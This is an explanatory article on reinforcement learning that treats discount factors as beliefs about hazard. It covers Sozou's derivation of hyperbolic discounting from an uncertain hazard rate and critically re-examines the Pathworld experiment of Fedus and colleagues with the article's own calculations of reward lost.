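# Discount factors as beliefs about hazard, and whether discounting protects reinforcement-learning policies from risks they were not trained under

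## Reading a discount factor as a probability of survival

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Everything outside the agent is called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes a new state. Most researchers also fix a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% as much as an immediate one.

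The same arithmetic applies to an agent that may stop existing. If it has a 99% chance of surviving each step, it has about a 90% chance of surviving ten, so the expected value of a reward due after ten steps is about 90% of the full reward. One can therefore read a discount factor as a belief about how dangerous the environment is. Some researchers have concluded from this that discounting during training prepares an agent for dangers that were absent from training, but whether that follows depends a good deal on the danger.

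### States, policies and value

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If searching on a low charge drains the battery, someone has to rescue the robot, and the robot receives a reward of −3.

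A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, each with its discount:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the reward t steps from now. The value function gives, for each state, the return that a policy earns on average from there. Learning then means looking for the policy with the highest value.

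One technical reason to discount is that an undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite in a task that never ends. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the return is finite and the standard methods of computing values converge. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, offers three interpretations of γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick for bounding the sum. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) separates tasks in which γ describes something real, such as the chance that an engine fails or someone shuts a robot down, from tasks to which the designer adds it artificially. In both cases γ can be read as a survival probability, since the arithmetic is the same, but in the artificial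 case the designer did not choose its value because they believed it was the chance of survival.

### Why the two calculations agree

Take any policy and run it in a safe environment, where nothing stops the agent. Write E[Rₜ] for its average reward t steps from the start. Its discounted value is

E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

We can build a hazardous environment by multiplying every transition probability by γ and leaving rewards undiscounted. The probability of a path of t steps is a product containing t transition probabilities, so it is multiplied by γᵗ. This holds for every path of that length, so the average reward at step t becomes γᵗE[Rₜ]. Adding up these averages gives the series above, term for term. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, prove the equivalence this way for every policy, state and first action.

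The transition probabilities from each state now add up to γ instead of 1, and the remaining 1−γ is the probability that the run ends. It is often convenient to represent this ending as a transition to an absorbing state, which no action leaves and where every reward is zero. For example, if an action originally led to state A with probability 70% and to state B with 30%, at γ = 0.99 it leads to A with 69.3%, to B with 29.7% and to the end state with 1%. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this construction to replace discounting with a chance of stopping, and Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend the idea to stopping rates that change over time.

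The end state also gives a second proof. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the average value of whatever comes next. In the safe environment with discounting,

V(s) = r(s) + γ × (average V of the next state)

and in the hazardous environment without discounting,

V(s) = r(s) + γ × (average V of the next state) + (1−γ) × V(end)

where both averages use the original transition probabilities. Since V(end) is zero, the two equations are identical at every state. With γ below 1 they have only one solution, so the values must agree.

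A third interpretation is that the agent's lifetime is drawn at random before the run begins. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, let the lifetime be exactly m steps with probability γᵐ(1−γ). A reward n steps ahead counts only if the lifetime lasts at least n steps, which happens with probability γⁿ. They trace the observation to Derman in 1970. The draw must not depend on the policy, a condition their proof uses explicitly.

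### What the numbers look like

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long things last, the survival function gives the probability that the agent is still running after t steps, which here is γᵗ. The hazard rate λ is the rate at which a running agent stops, and Fedus and colleagues relate it to the discount factor by γ = exp(−λ). At γ = 0.99 the hazard rate is 0.01005, very close to the 1% chance of stopping per step, but the difference between the two grows as the hazard rate rises.

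People also describe a discount factor by its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), the number of steps that carry most of the weight in the return. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026), for example, uses discount factors whose horizons roughly double from one to the next, from 2 steps at γ = 0.5 to 512 at γ = 0.998. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps. The first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Under the survival reading, 100 is also the average number of steps on which the agent can collect a reward, including the first.

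For example, the discount factor determines whether an agent chooses a reward of 1 after 1 step or 2 after 10 steps.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping per step | 1% | 10% |
| Effective horizon | 100 steps | 10 steps |
| Half-life of a reward's weight | about 69 steps | about 6.6 steps |
| Value of 1 after 1 step | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Value of 2 after 10 steps | 1.81 | 0.70 |

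At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth almost twice as much as taking the small reward, while at γ = 0.9 the agent should take the small reward. The two options are equal when γ⁹ = ½, which gives γ ≈ 0.926, or a 7.4% chance of stopping per step.

Read literally as a probability of surviving each step, an ordinary-looking discount factor can imply a very short lifetime. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an industrial process that makes one decision an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That is about 175,000 steps, so the matching γ is roughly 0.999998. An engineer who set γ = 0.99 for the same plant would be planning as though it had an even chance of failing within three days.

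### What the equivalence assumes

For this reading to hold, the hazard must be the same at every step and in every state, whatever the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a single γ may misdescribe termination that depends on states or actions, such as the failure of a machine that wears out faster the harder it runs. The rate must also be known, because an uncertain rate produces hyperbolic weights instead. Schultheis and colleagues note that a known constant rate is the only memoryless case. Under such a rate, an agent that has survived 500 steps faces the same prospects as one that has just started, so it has no reason to change its policy with age.

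The survival reading also requires that stopping itself bring no reward or penalty. Suppose stopping carries a penalty C, such as the price of a wrecked robot. If the task has no natural end, the agent eventually stops under every policy and incurs C exactly once, so all values fall by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. But most tasks do end, and in those a slower route is more likely to incur the penalty. In the choice above at γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of stopping before the small reward arrives and a 9.6% chance before the large one. Once C exceeds about 9.6, the small reward is the better choice, but an agent trained with γ = 0.99 and no such penalty will still go for the large one.

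Finally, the equivalence requires that only expected reward matters. Ribera Borrell and colleagues warn that it "only holds in expectation". In the safe environment, the reward of 2 after 10 steps has a discounted value of 1.81 on every run. In the hazardous environment, the agent receives the full 2 on about nine runs in ten and nothing on the rest. An operator who must avoid runs that earn nothing has good reason to treat the two environments differently, but discounting assigns them the same value.

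### What "risks they were not trained under" could mean

Fedus and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that learning with a discount function can be interpreted as making policies robust to "the associated hazard distribution". In the next sentence, they describe discounting as a tool to ensure that deployed policies "perform well even under risks they were not trained under". This second claim is broader because it omits the word "associated", which limited the first claim to the hazard distribution that corresponds to the discount function.

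The narrow claim is true: a policy trained with discount γ in a safe environment has the same value, undiscounted, in an environment that stops the agent with probability 1−γ at each step. This holds even if the agent is never stopped during training, but it requires the right γ. Fedus and colleagues say that a single true hazard rate λ has one matching discount factor, exp(−λ). The right choice also depends on how the operator scores the result, because the training discount, used to learn the policy, can differ from the evaluation discount, used to judge it. If the operator values early rewards more, at 0.99 per step, and the agent also faces a 1% hazard per step, the matching training discount is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

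Discounted policies sometimes also choose well under a fixed hazard other than the one that matches their discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 1966 result of Smallwood's that, for a finite Markov decision process, the range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, within each of which some policy is best throughout. In the choice between 1 and 2, a policy trained at γ = 0.99 chooses correctly only if the hazard is below 7.4%. At a 10% hazard, it earns 0.70 on average where 0.90 was available. A policy can also lose reward by being too cautious. If it is trained at γ = 0.9 and run under a 1% hazard, it earns 0.99 on average where 1.81 was available.

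When there is some hazard, an agent trained with discounting can do worse than one trained without it, as a two-branch example from Samiei and colleagues shows. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². Left is better when γ is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72, and right is better in between. An agent trained at γ = 0.5 goes right, because 12.5 is more than 10. In an environment with a 10% hazard, that policy earns 4.5 on average, while an agent trained with no discounting would go left and earn 10. Training at γ = 0.5 amounts to assuming that the agent will probably be gone before the penalty arrives, but under a 10% hazard it usually survives long enough to incur it.

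The equivalence does not show that discounting protects against other kinds of danger, such as a slippery floor, a failing sensor or a region where accidents are common, though this broadest claim is perhaps the one a reader is most likely to take from the word "risks". Multiplying every transition probability by γ leaves the relative odds of the surviving outcomes unchanged, so the discount carries no information about which places or actions are dangerous. Suppose two corridors lead to the same reward of 2, one in 9 steps and the other in 10, and both are safe in training. Every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 favours the shorter one. If the shorter corridor turns out after training to carry a 5% chance of stopping per step, and the longer one none, the discounted policy collects 1.26 on average, when the longer corridor would have given a certain 2. An undiscounted agent would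 have been indifferent between the two corridors.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models discounting and survival separately, representing the discount by a random time that is independent of the survival process. In their suggestions for future work, Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that hazard may depend on both the policy and the environment, and that an agent whose policy leads it into dangerous states will face more hazard.

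## Sozou's model: an uncertain hazard produces hyperbolic discounting

Using a single discount factor as a survival probability means assuming that you know the hazard rate exactly. In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998), Peter Sozou derived the correct discount function for a rate that is constant but unknown. He wanted to explain hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay t is weighted by roughly 1/(1+kt). Many experiments have found this pattern in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons, as Fedus and colleagues recount. Sozou showed that this weighting, which economists have often called irrational, is correct for an agent with a particular belief about hazard.

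### From a hazard prior to a discount function

Suppose an agent thinks its hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.1 per step. At the lower rate it has a 90% chance of surviving 10 steps, and at the higher rate 37%, so its overall chance is the average, 64%. For 50 steps the two chances are 61% and 0.7%, with an average of 31%. If the agent instead discounted at the average rate, 0.055, it would put its chance of surviving 50 steps at only 6%.

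Sozou's argument does the same with a whole range of rates. Let p(λ) be the hazard prior, the probability distribution over hazard rates that the agent holds before it acts. For each λ the chance of surviving t steps is exp(−λt), so the overall chance is

s(t) = ∫ p(λ) exp(−λt) dλ

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Mathematicians call s the Laplace transform of p. An agent that cares only about expected reward should multiply a reward due at t by s(t), which makes s its discount function.

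To get hyperbolic discounting, Sozou used an exponential prior, p(λ) = (1/k) exp(−λ/k). It has mean k and makes low hazards likelier than high ones. Substituting it gives

s(t) = (1/k) ∫ exp(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

Other priors give other discount functions. If the agent knows the rate, all the probability is on one λ and the integral is exp(−λt). If every rate between 0 and k is equally likely, integrating (1/k) exp(−λt) over that range gives (1 − exp(−kt))/(kt). Schultheis and colleagues use a gamma prior with shape parameter a and rate parameter b, whose density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ). Multiplying by exp(−λt) only changes b to b + t in the exponent, and the integral is (b/(b+t))ᵃ. The exponential prior is the special case with a = 1 and b = 1/k.

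The table compares the four for a mean hazard of 0.01, using k = 0.02 for the uniform prior, and a = 2 and b = 200 for the gamma.

| Hazard prior | Discount function | Expected hazard after surviving t steps | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate λ | exp(−λt) | λ | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Uniform from 0 to k | (1 − exp(−kt))/(kt) | 1/t − k/(exp(kt) − 1) | 0.43 | 0.10 |
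| Gamma, shape a and rate b | (b/(b+t))ᵃ | a/(b+t) | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Exponential, mean k | 1/(1+kt) | k/(1+kt) | 0.50 | 0.17 |

At 10 steps all four weights are about 0.91, but by 500 steps a reward's weight is about 25 times as large under the exponential prior as under a known hazard. At long delays the weight depends mostly on how much probability the prior puts on hazard rates near zero. The weight under the uniform prior overtakes the weight under the gamma prior between 100 and 500 steps because this particular gamma density falls to zero at λ = 0.

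Discounting is supposed to keep the total value of future rewards finite, but that total can still be infinite if the prior puts a lot of probability on hazard rates near zero. Under the exponential prior, a steady reward of 1 per step has infinite value because the weights 1/(1+kt) add up without limit. Schultheis and colleagues prove that with a gamma prior and bounded rewards, the total is finite if the shape parameter is above 1. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end.

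### Why the average falls more slowly than an exponential

The agent's actual hazard is constant in this model, but the longer the agent survives, the more likely it is that its hazard is low, because an agent with a high hazard rarely survives for long. In the two-rate example, the probability that the hazard is 0.01 starts at 50%. It rises to 71% if the agent survives 10 steps and to 99% if it survives 50.

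With a continuous prior, Bayes' rule multiplies p(λ) by the chance of having survived, exp(−λt), and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. For the exponential prior the product is proportional to exp(−λ(1/k + t)), which is another exponential distribution, with mean

k/(1+kt)

An agent that began with an expected hazard of 0.01 therefore expects 0.005 after surviving 100 steps and 0.001 after surviving 900.

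The discount rate at step t is the proportional rate at which the discount function s(t) declines, −s′(t)/s(t). Differentiating s(t) shows that this rate equals the hazard the agent would expect after surviving t steps. Differentiating again shows that the expected hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the agent's belief about the hazard at that point. The discount rate therefore declines for as long as the agent is unsure of its hazard.

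With an uncertain hazard, delaying two rewards equally can reverse the agent's choice between them. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 after 1 step and 2 after 10 steps, an exponential prior with mean 0.2 makes the small reward worth 0.83 and the large one 0.67, so the agent should take the small one. If both rewards are 20 steps further away, they are worth 0.19 and 0.29, and the agent should plan to wait for the large one. The choice then matters only if the agent survives the first 20 steps, and in that case its hazard is probably low. With a known hazard, the extra 20 steps would shrink both values by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged.

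This requires the unknown hazard to stay the same throughout a run. Fedus and colleagues sample one hazard rate at the start of each episode. Their equivalence between discounting and hazard holds for each known rate λ, so it also holds on average over a prior. If the environment instead drew a new rate at every step, the agent would learn nothing about the next step from having survived. Its chance of surviving each step would be the average of exp(−λ), which is 1/(1+k) for the exponential prior, and the right discount function would be an exponential with that chance as its discount factor.

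### Which discount functions correspond to a prior

Some discount functions are not averages of exponentials, whatever the prior. In continuous time, a discount function is such an average exactly when it is completely monotone, meaning that it is continuous and its successive derivatives alternate in sign without end. The function falls, the fall slows down, the slowing tapers off, and so on. This condition comes from a theorem that Bernstein proved in 1928, which *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (2018) restates for discount functions.

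Reinforcement learning usually runs in discrete steps, so it is easier to put the prior on discount factors than on hazard rates. Each hazard rate λ has its own discount factor γ = exp(−λ), and the weight at step t is the average of γᵗ over the prior. Hausdorff proved in 1921 that a sequence of nonnegative weights starting at 1 corresponds to exactly one prior if it meets a condition on the drops from each weight to the next. The drops must never be negative and never grow, the amounts by which they shrink must never grow either, and so on through all higher differences.

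*Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (2024) reports that most commonly used discount functions, including the exponential and the hyperbolic, are weighted averages of exponentials. *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle* counts exp(−ctᵐ) as completely monotone, which would make it such an average, for all positive c and m. This is false when m is above 1, because the implied hazard then rises with time, and averaging over constant hazards can never produce a rising hazard.

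Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a common simplification in economics, passes the discrete test. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, ..., so every future reward is multiplied once by β in addition to the usual exponential discount. Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99. The matching prior puts 70% on a discount factor of 0.99 and 30% on a discount factor of zero, under which the agent is certain to stop before the next step. Both possibilities contribute at step 0, but only the first contributes afterwards, which gives a weight of 0.7 × 0.99ᵗ. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, describes a matching situation in which some promises of future payment are good, others are worthless, and the recipient cannot tell them apart. In continuous time, the sudden drop at time zero violates Bernstein's condition.

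A small change to the quasi-hyperbolic form breaks the correspondence. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) studies a generalised version with a steeper discount rate up to some switch point and a gentler one after it. Suppose the chance of surviving is 50% for each of the first two steps and 90% for every later step. The implied hazard falls, as it does under Sozou's model, but no prior over constant hazards produces these weights. Because survival stays at exactly 90% from the third step on, every agent still running after two steps must have a hazard of 10%. The others must all have stopped by then, which a constant hazard guarantees only if it is 100%, so they would have stopped at the first step. Survival on the second step would then be 90%, which contradicts the assumed 50%.

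A hard cut-off after several steps also cannot come from uncertainty about a constant hazard, for a simpler reason. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), give the example of a fixed lifetime, in which rewards keep their full weight up to some horizon and have none beyond it. Such an agent is certain to survive its first step, so a constant hazard would have to be zero, and the agent would then never stop. The cut-off is still a valid survival function for a machine with a fixed operating life.

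Fedus and colleagues' method of building discount functions from exponentials allows negative weights, so it can produce functions that no prior over constant hazards can. For example, 1.5 × 0.9ᵗ − 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ has values of 1, 0.95 and 0.895 at t = 0, 1 and 2. It falls by 0.05 and then by 0.055, as the survival probability of a machine that wears out might. An agent can still be trained with this discount function.

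### Whether a discount function reveals a belief about hazard

An agent may discount hyperbolically without believing anything about hazard. Halevy points out that an outside observer sees only the combined effect of time preference (preferring earlier rewards even when they are certain) and the probability of receiving the reward. The weights 1/(1+kt) could come entirely from an uncertain hazard, entirely from time preference, or from both, with each contributing a factor of 1/√(1+kt).

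Halevy narrows this down by assuming that an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has no reason to depart from its original plan. The agent's pure time preference must then be exponential, whatever its chances of survival, so any decline in its discount rate must come from a declining hazard. This result depends on a kind of consistency that many researchers doubt people have.

Even with that assumption, a declining hazard can arise when the true hazard is not constant. In Halevy's model of human mortality, each person's hazard rises with age, but people differ in frailty and nobody knows their own. Suppose everyone's hazard grows by about 5% per step, and the prior for the starting hazard is exponential with mean 0.1. People who survive learn that they are probably less frail than they first expected, fast enough to outweigh the effect of ageing. Their expected hazard therefore falls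 from 0.1 towards 0.05, even though each person's true hazard is rising.

Uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can have a similar effect. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, imagine a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, with a constant hazard r that a flock of crows will eat them first. The berries will probably ripen at time T, but at every moment before then there is a small chance, at rate q, that they ripen early. The weight the bird should give them is

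q ∫ exp(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) exp(−rT)

where the integral runs from 0 to T. The first term covers early ripening and the second covers ripening on time.

With r = 0.1 and q = 0.02, fruit expected in 10 steps gets a weight of 0.42, fruit expected in 20 steps gets 0.25, and fruit expected in 30 gets 0.21. An observer who compared these weights with the expected dates would calculate an average discount rate of 0.087 over the first ten steps, 0.050 over the next ten and 0.019 over the last ten. This falling rate looks a lot like the result of Sozou's uncertain hazard, but the bird's hazard is known and stays at 0.1. The rate appears to fall because fruit with a later expected date has more chances to ripen early.

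Dasgupta and Maskin also object that Sozou's model makes an agent more patient as a reward draws near, since surviving the wait lowers its expected hazard, whereas people often become less patient. Epper and Fehr-Duda, in *Risk in Time*, explain declining discount rates in another way. They assume that the survival risk is constant but that people distort probabilities when they weigh them.

In reinforcement learning the inference is even weaker, because designers often choose a discount function for technical reasons. Fedus and colleagues note that researchers have recently treated γ as a hyperparameter to tune.

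### What experiments with people have found

Psychologists and economists have tested the implicit risk hypothesis, a related idea that people discount delayed rewards because they doubt the rewards will arrive, even when an experimenter presents them as certain.

In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) had 31 students in Tokyo choose between immediate and delayed sums of hypothetical money, with delays from one week to 25 years. They then asked the students to estimate their chance of receiving each delayed sum. The estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, as Sozou's model predicts, and students whose estimates fell faster also tended to discount more steeply (rank correlation 0.47).

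However, the amounts do not match. The median fitted rates imply that students gave a payment due in a year about a 66% chance of arriving but valued it at about 85% of an immediate one. If they had valued a delayed payment at its size times its probability, it would have been worth no more than 66% of an immediate one. A taste for gambling does not seem to explain the gap, since the median student valued explicit gambles at close to their expected payoff. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that perceived risk does not fully account for discounting. They add that the hyperbolic shape might not reflect uncertainty about hazard, because a single known hazard would also produce it if people's sense of time grows with the logarithm of the actual delay.

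Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, criticise this design because the students gave their probabilities after making their choices and were told to think back to those choices, which may have created the link between the two. In their own study, 42 students instead judged how likely everyday situations were to continue, such as whether a college course place that had been open for twelve weeks would stay open for another week. The average answer across the six situations rose from 0.48 when things had stayed the same for a short time to 0.53 when they had done so for longest. This rise fits a fixed but unknown hazard and a hazard that actually declines equally well.

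Students whose answers implied a more hyperbolic survival function also discounted more hyperbolically, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but their overall discount rates were not significantly related to the level of risk they perceived. Luhmann and Bixter take this as support for the view that implicit risk is a prime factor in discounting. A correlation of 0.37 leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

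## Pathworld: trained without hazard, tested with it

Fedus and colleagues tested their claim about unseen risks in Pathworld, a small environment they designed. They trained the agent with a hyperbolic discount and no hazard, then compared its value estimates with the undiscounted rewards it would collect on average if a hazard could stop it along the way. The two matched closely. However, the experiment measured how accurately the agent values each path, and an agent can choose the best path even if its values are quite inaccurate.

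### A single choice of path

The agent in Pathworld chooses one path at the start and follows it until it reaches the end or something stops it. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end, so path 2 gives 2 after 4 steps and path 10 gives 10 after 100. Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help most when larger rewards take longer to reach, as they do here, and the hazard rate is uncertain. If the shortest path also had the largest reward, every discount function would favour it.

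The paper models the danger as a hazardous Markov decision process, which adds a distribution of hazard rates and a general discount function to the usual model. The environment draws one hazard rate λ for each episode (one run from beginning to end), and the agent never observes the rate. In Pathworld, the rates come from an exponential distribution with mean k = 0.05, which means roughly a 5% chance of stopping at each step.

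This is a fixed hazard, so a long path is more dangerous than a short one only because it takes longer. Averaged over the possible hazard rates, the chance of surviving i² steps is 1/(1+0.05i²), and the true value of path i is therefore

i / (1 + 0.05i²)

Paths 4 and 5 tie for the best value, at 2.22. (A caption in the paper gives the risk of missing the reward as 1 − exp(−λ) raised to the power of the path's length, which would make longer paths safer. The correct expression is 1 − exp(−λi²), and the paper's numerical results agree with it.)

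The agent faces none of this danger in training. It learns that path 4 gives a reward of 4 after 16 steps, multiplies that by 0.556, the hyperbolic weight for 16 steps, and gets 2.22. Because discounting and hazard are equivalent, this is also the path's true value under hazard, provided that the agent computes its hyperbolic values correctly. That computation is harder than it looks, and most of the experiment tests it.

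### Combining many discount factors

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent adjusts its estimate after every step towards

reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

This works because exponential weights all change by the same factor when the agent moves one step closer to its future rewards. With hyperbolic weights, the factor depends on how far away the reward is. At k = 0.05, moving one step closer raises the weight of a reward 1 step away by 5%, but raises the weight of a reward 21 steps away by only 2.5%, so multiplying the next state's value by a fixed number doesn't give the present state's value.

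Fedus and colleagues get around this by learning a separate set of Q-values for each of many discount factors, using ordinary Q-learning for each, and then adding them up. As an exponential prior over hazard rates implies, the hyperbolic discount function is a weighted average of exponential ones:

1/(1+kt) = ∫ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. A return is a sum of rewards multiplied by their weights, so averaging the Q-values with the same w(γ) gives the hyperbolic Q-value. The agent then takes the action for which this combined value is highest.

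Averaging the exponential weights from a handful of discount factors can come close to the hyperbolic weight. With 0.891, 0.942, 0.966, 0.982 and 0.995 counted equally, the average weight on a reward 16 steps away is 0.56, the same as the hyperbolic weight to two decimal places. At 100 steps, the average is 0.16 and the hyperbolic weight is 0.17. Fedus and colleagues instead approximate the integral with rectangles, placing the discount factors closer together near 1. Their rectangles lie under the curve, so the approximation is slightly low.

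Learning tends to become unstable as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so the researchers set a maximum. Lower maximums produced larger errors. The mean squared error (the average squared difference between estimated and true values) was 0.002 with a maximum of 0.999, 0.233 with 0.99, and 1.638 with 0.95. At k = 0.05, about 18% of the weight in the integral belongs to discount factors above 0.99, which account for much of the value of distant rewards.

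The averaging formula holds when every Q-value refers to the same policy, but Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy for each discount factor. In a task with several decisions, these policies can differ, and the average may then not be the value of any policy the agent could follow. Pathworld avoids this problem because the agent makes no more decisions after choosing its path.

*UGAE* (2023), by other researchers, describes a variation that applies any discount function directly to the sequence of rewards in an episode, without learning a value for each discount factor. This variation loses accuracy because it restarts the discount function whenever it uses an estimated value in place of later rewards, and only an exponential function can be restarted without changing the relative weights of the rewards.

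Samiei and colleagues keep the separate Q-values but let the agent learn how to weight them. A small network maps the current state to positive weights that add up to 1, and training adjusts these weights to reduce the error in predicting undiscounted reward. They ran the method on three grid-world tasks in succession, switching every 4,000 episodes. It earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, comparable to the best single discount factor for each task. In the third task, however, the network gave more weight to poorer discount factors in five of the runs.

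Weights learned from reward depend on what happened in training, so if the training environment was safe, they contain no information about how dangerous a later one will be. The fixed weights in Pathworld avoid this problem because they encode a belief about danger that the designer supplied.

### How accurate the values were

In the main Pathworld test, the agent's hyperbolic discount used k = 0.05, matching the true distribution of hazard rates, and its mean squared error was 0.002. Of the single discount factors that Fedus and colleagues tried, γ = 0.975 had the lowest error, 0.566, and the others ranged from 1.461 to 2.809.

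These results show that the algorithm approximates a hyperbolic discount well. They are weaker evidence that discounting prepares an agent for unfamiliar danger, because the designers gave the agent the same distribution from which they then drew the hazards. An agent with exact hyperbolic values would therefore have had zero error by definition.

In two further tests, the hazard distribution the agent assumed did not match the one it was tested under. In one, the agent assumed an exponential distribution of hazard rates with the wrong mean. Its error was 0.493 at k = 0.1, 0.814 at k = 0.025 and 1.281 at k = 0.2. Fedus and colleagues conclude that even when k is wrong by a factor of two, the errors are generally lower than with a single discount factor. That is true of most of the discount factors they tried, but γ = 0.975 had a lower error than the agent with k = 0.025.

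In the other test, the true hazard rates were uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, with the same mean as before. The hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235. With exponential discounting, the error was 0.266 for γ = 0.975, 0.470 for γ = 0.95 and 4.029 for γ = 0.99. Fedus and colleagues take this as evidence that hyperbolic discounting is more robust than exponential discounting when the hazard prior has the wrong form.

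### How much reward the errors cost

An agent loses reward only if its errors lead it to a worse path. Fedus and colleagues do not report these losses, so the figures in this part are this reference's own calculations from the true value i/(1+0.05i²). These calculations use exact discount functions and leave out the small errors of the learned approximation.

The first table shows why γ = 0.975 can have a large error and still choose well.

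| Path | Steps | True value under hazard | Value at γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 6 | 36 | 2.14 | 2.41 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 225 | 1.22 | 0.05 |

The agent overvalues the middle paths and badly undervalues the long ones, but it still ranks path 4 first, so its choice loses nothing. The published errors for single discount factors match an average over fifteen paths. With fifteen paths, the five longest contribute 78% of the squared error at γ = 0.975, although none of them is close to the best choice. If Pathworld had stopped at path 10, the same agent's error would have been 0.18 instead of 0.566.

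The second table compares the published errors with the reward each agent would lose.

| Discount used by the agent | Mean squared error | Path chosen | True value of that path | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 | 4 or 5 | 2.22 | none |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 | 3 | 2.07 | 7% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 | 6 | 2.14 | 4% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 | 2 | 1.67 | 25% |
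| γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 4 | 2.22 | none |
| γ = 0.95 | 1.461 | 3 | 2.07 | 7% |
| γ = 0.9 | 2.253 | 2 | 1.67 | 25% |
| γ = 0.99 | 2.288 | 7 | 2.03 | 9% |
| γ = 0.75 | 2.809 | 1 | 0.95 | 57% |

Value error is a poor guide to lost reward here. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 has a lower error than the agent with γ = 0.975 but takes a worse path. The agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 have almost the same error, but the first loses 25% of the available reward and the second loses 9%. The agent with γ = 0.99 also loses much less than the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2, despite having nearly twice the error.

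The strength of the discounting matters more than its shape. A hyperbolic agent prefers a path near i = 1/√k, while an exponential agent with hazard rate λ prefers one near i = 1/√(2λ), so they prefer similar paths when λ is half of k. For k = 0.05 that means λ = 0.025, or γ ≈ 0.975, which is why that discount factor does so well. Doubling either parameter, to k = 0.1 or λ = 0.05 (γ ≈ 0.95), leads to path 3 and a 7% loss. Quadrupling either one leads to path 2 and a 25% loss.

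The hyperbolic shape also gives the agent no extra margin for error in this choice. An exponential agent loses nothing at any γ between about 0.960 and 0.983, which spans a factor of 2.5 in hazard rate. A hyperbolic agent loses nothing at any k between 0.033 and 0.083, also a factor of 2.5.

Hyperbolic discounting does have an advantage for a designer who knows the distribution of hazard rates and wants to set the discount without trying out values. They can simply use k = 0.05. If they instead converted the mean hazard rate of 0.05 to a single discount factor, they would get γ = 0.951, and the agent would choose path 3 and lose 7%. They could not learn from the hazard-free training environment that γ = 0.975 was a better choice.

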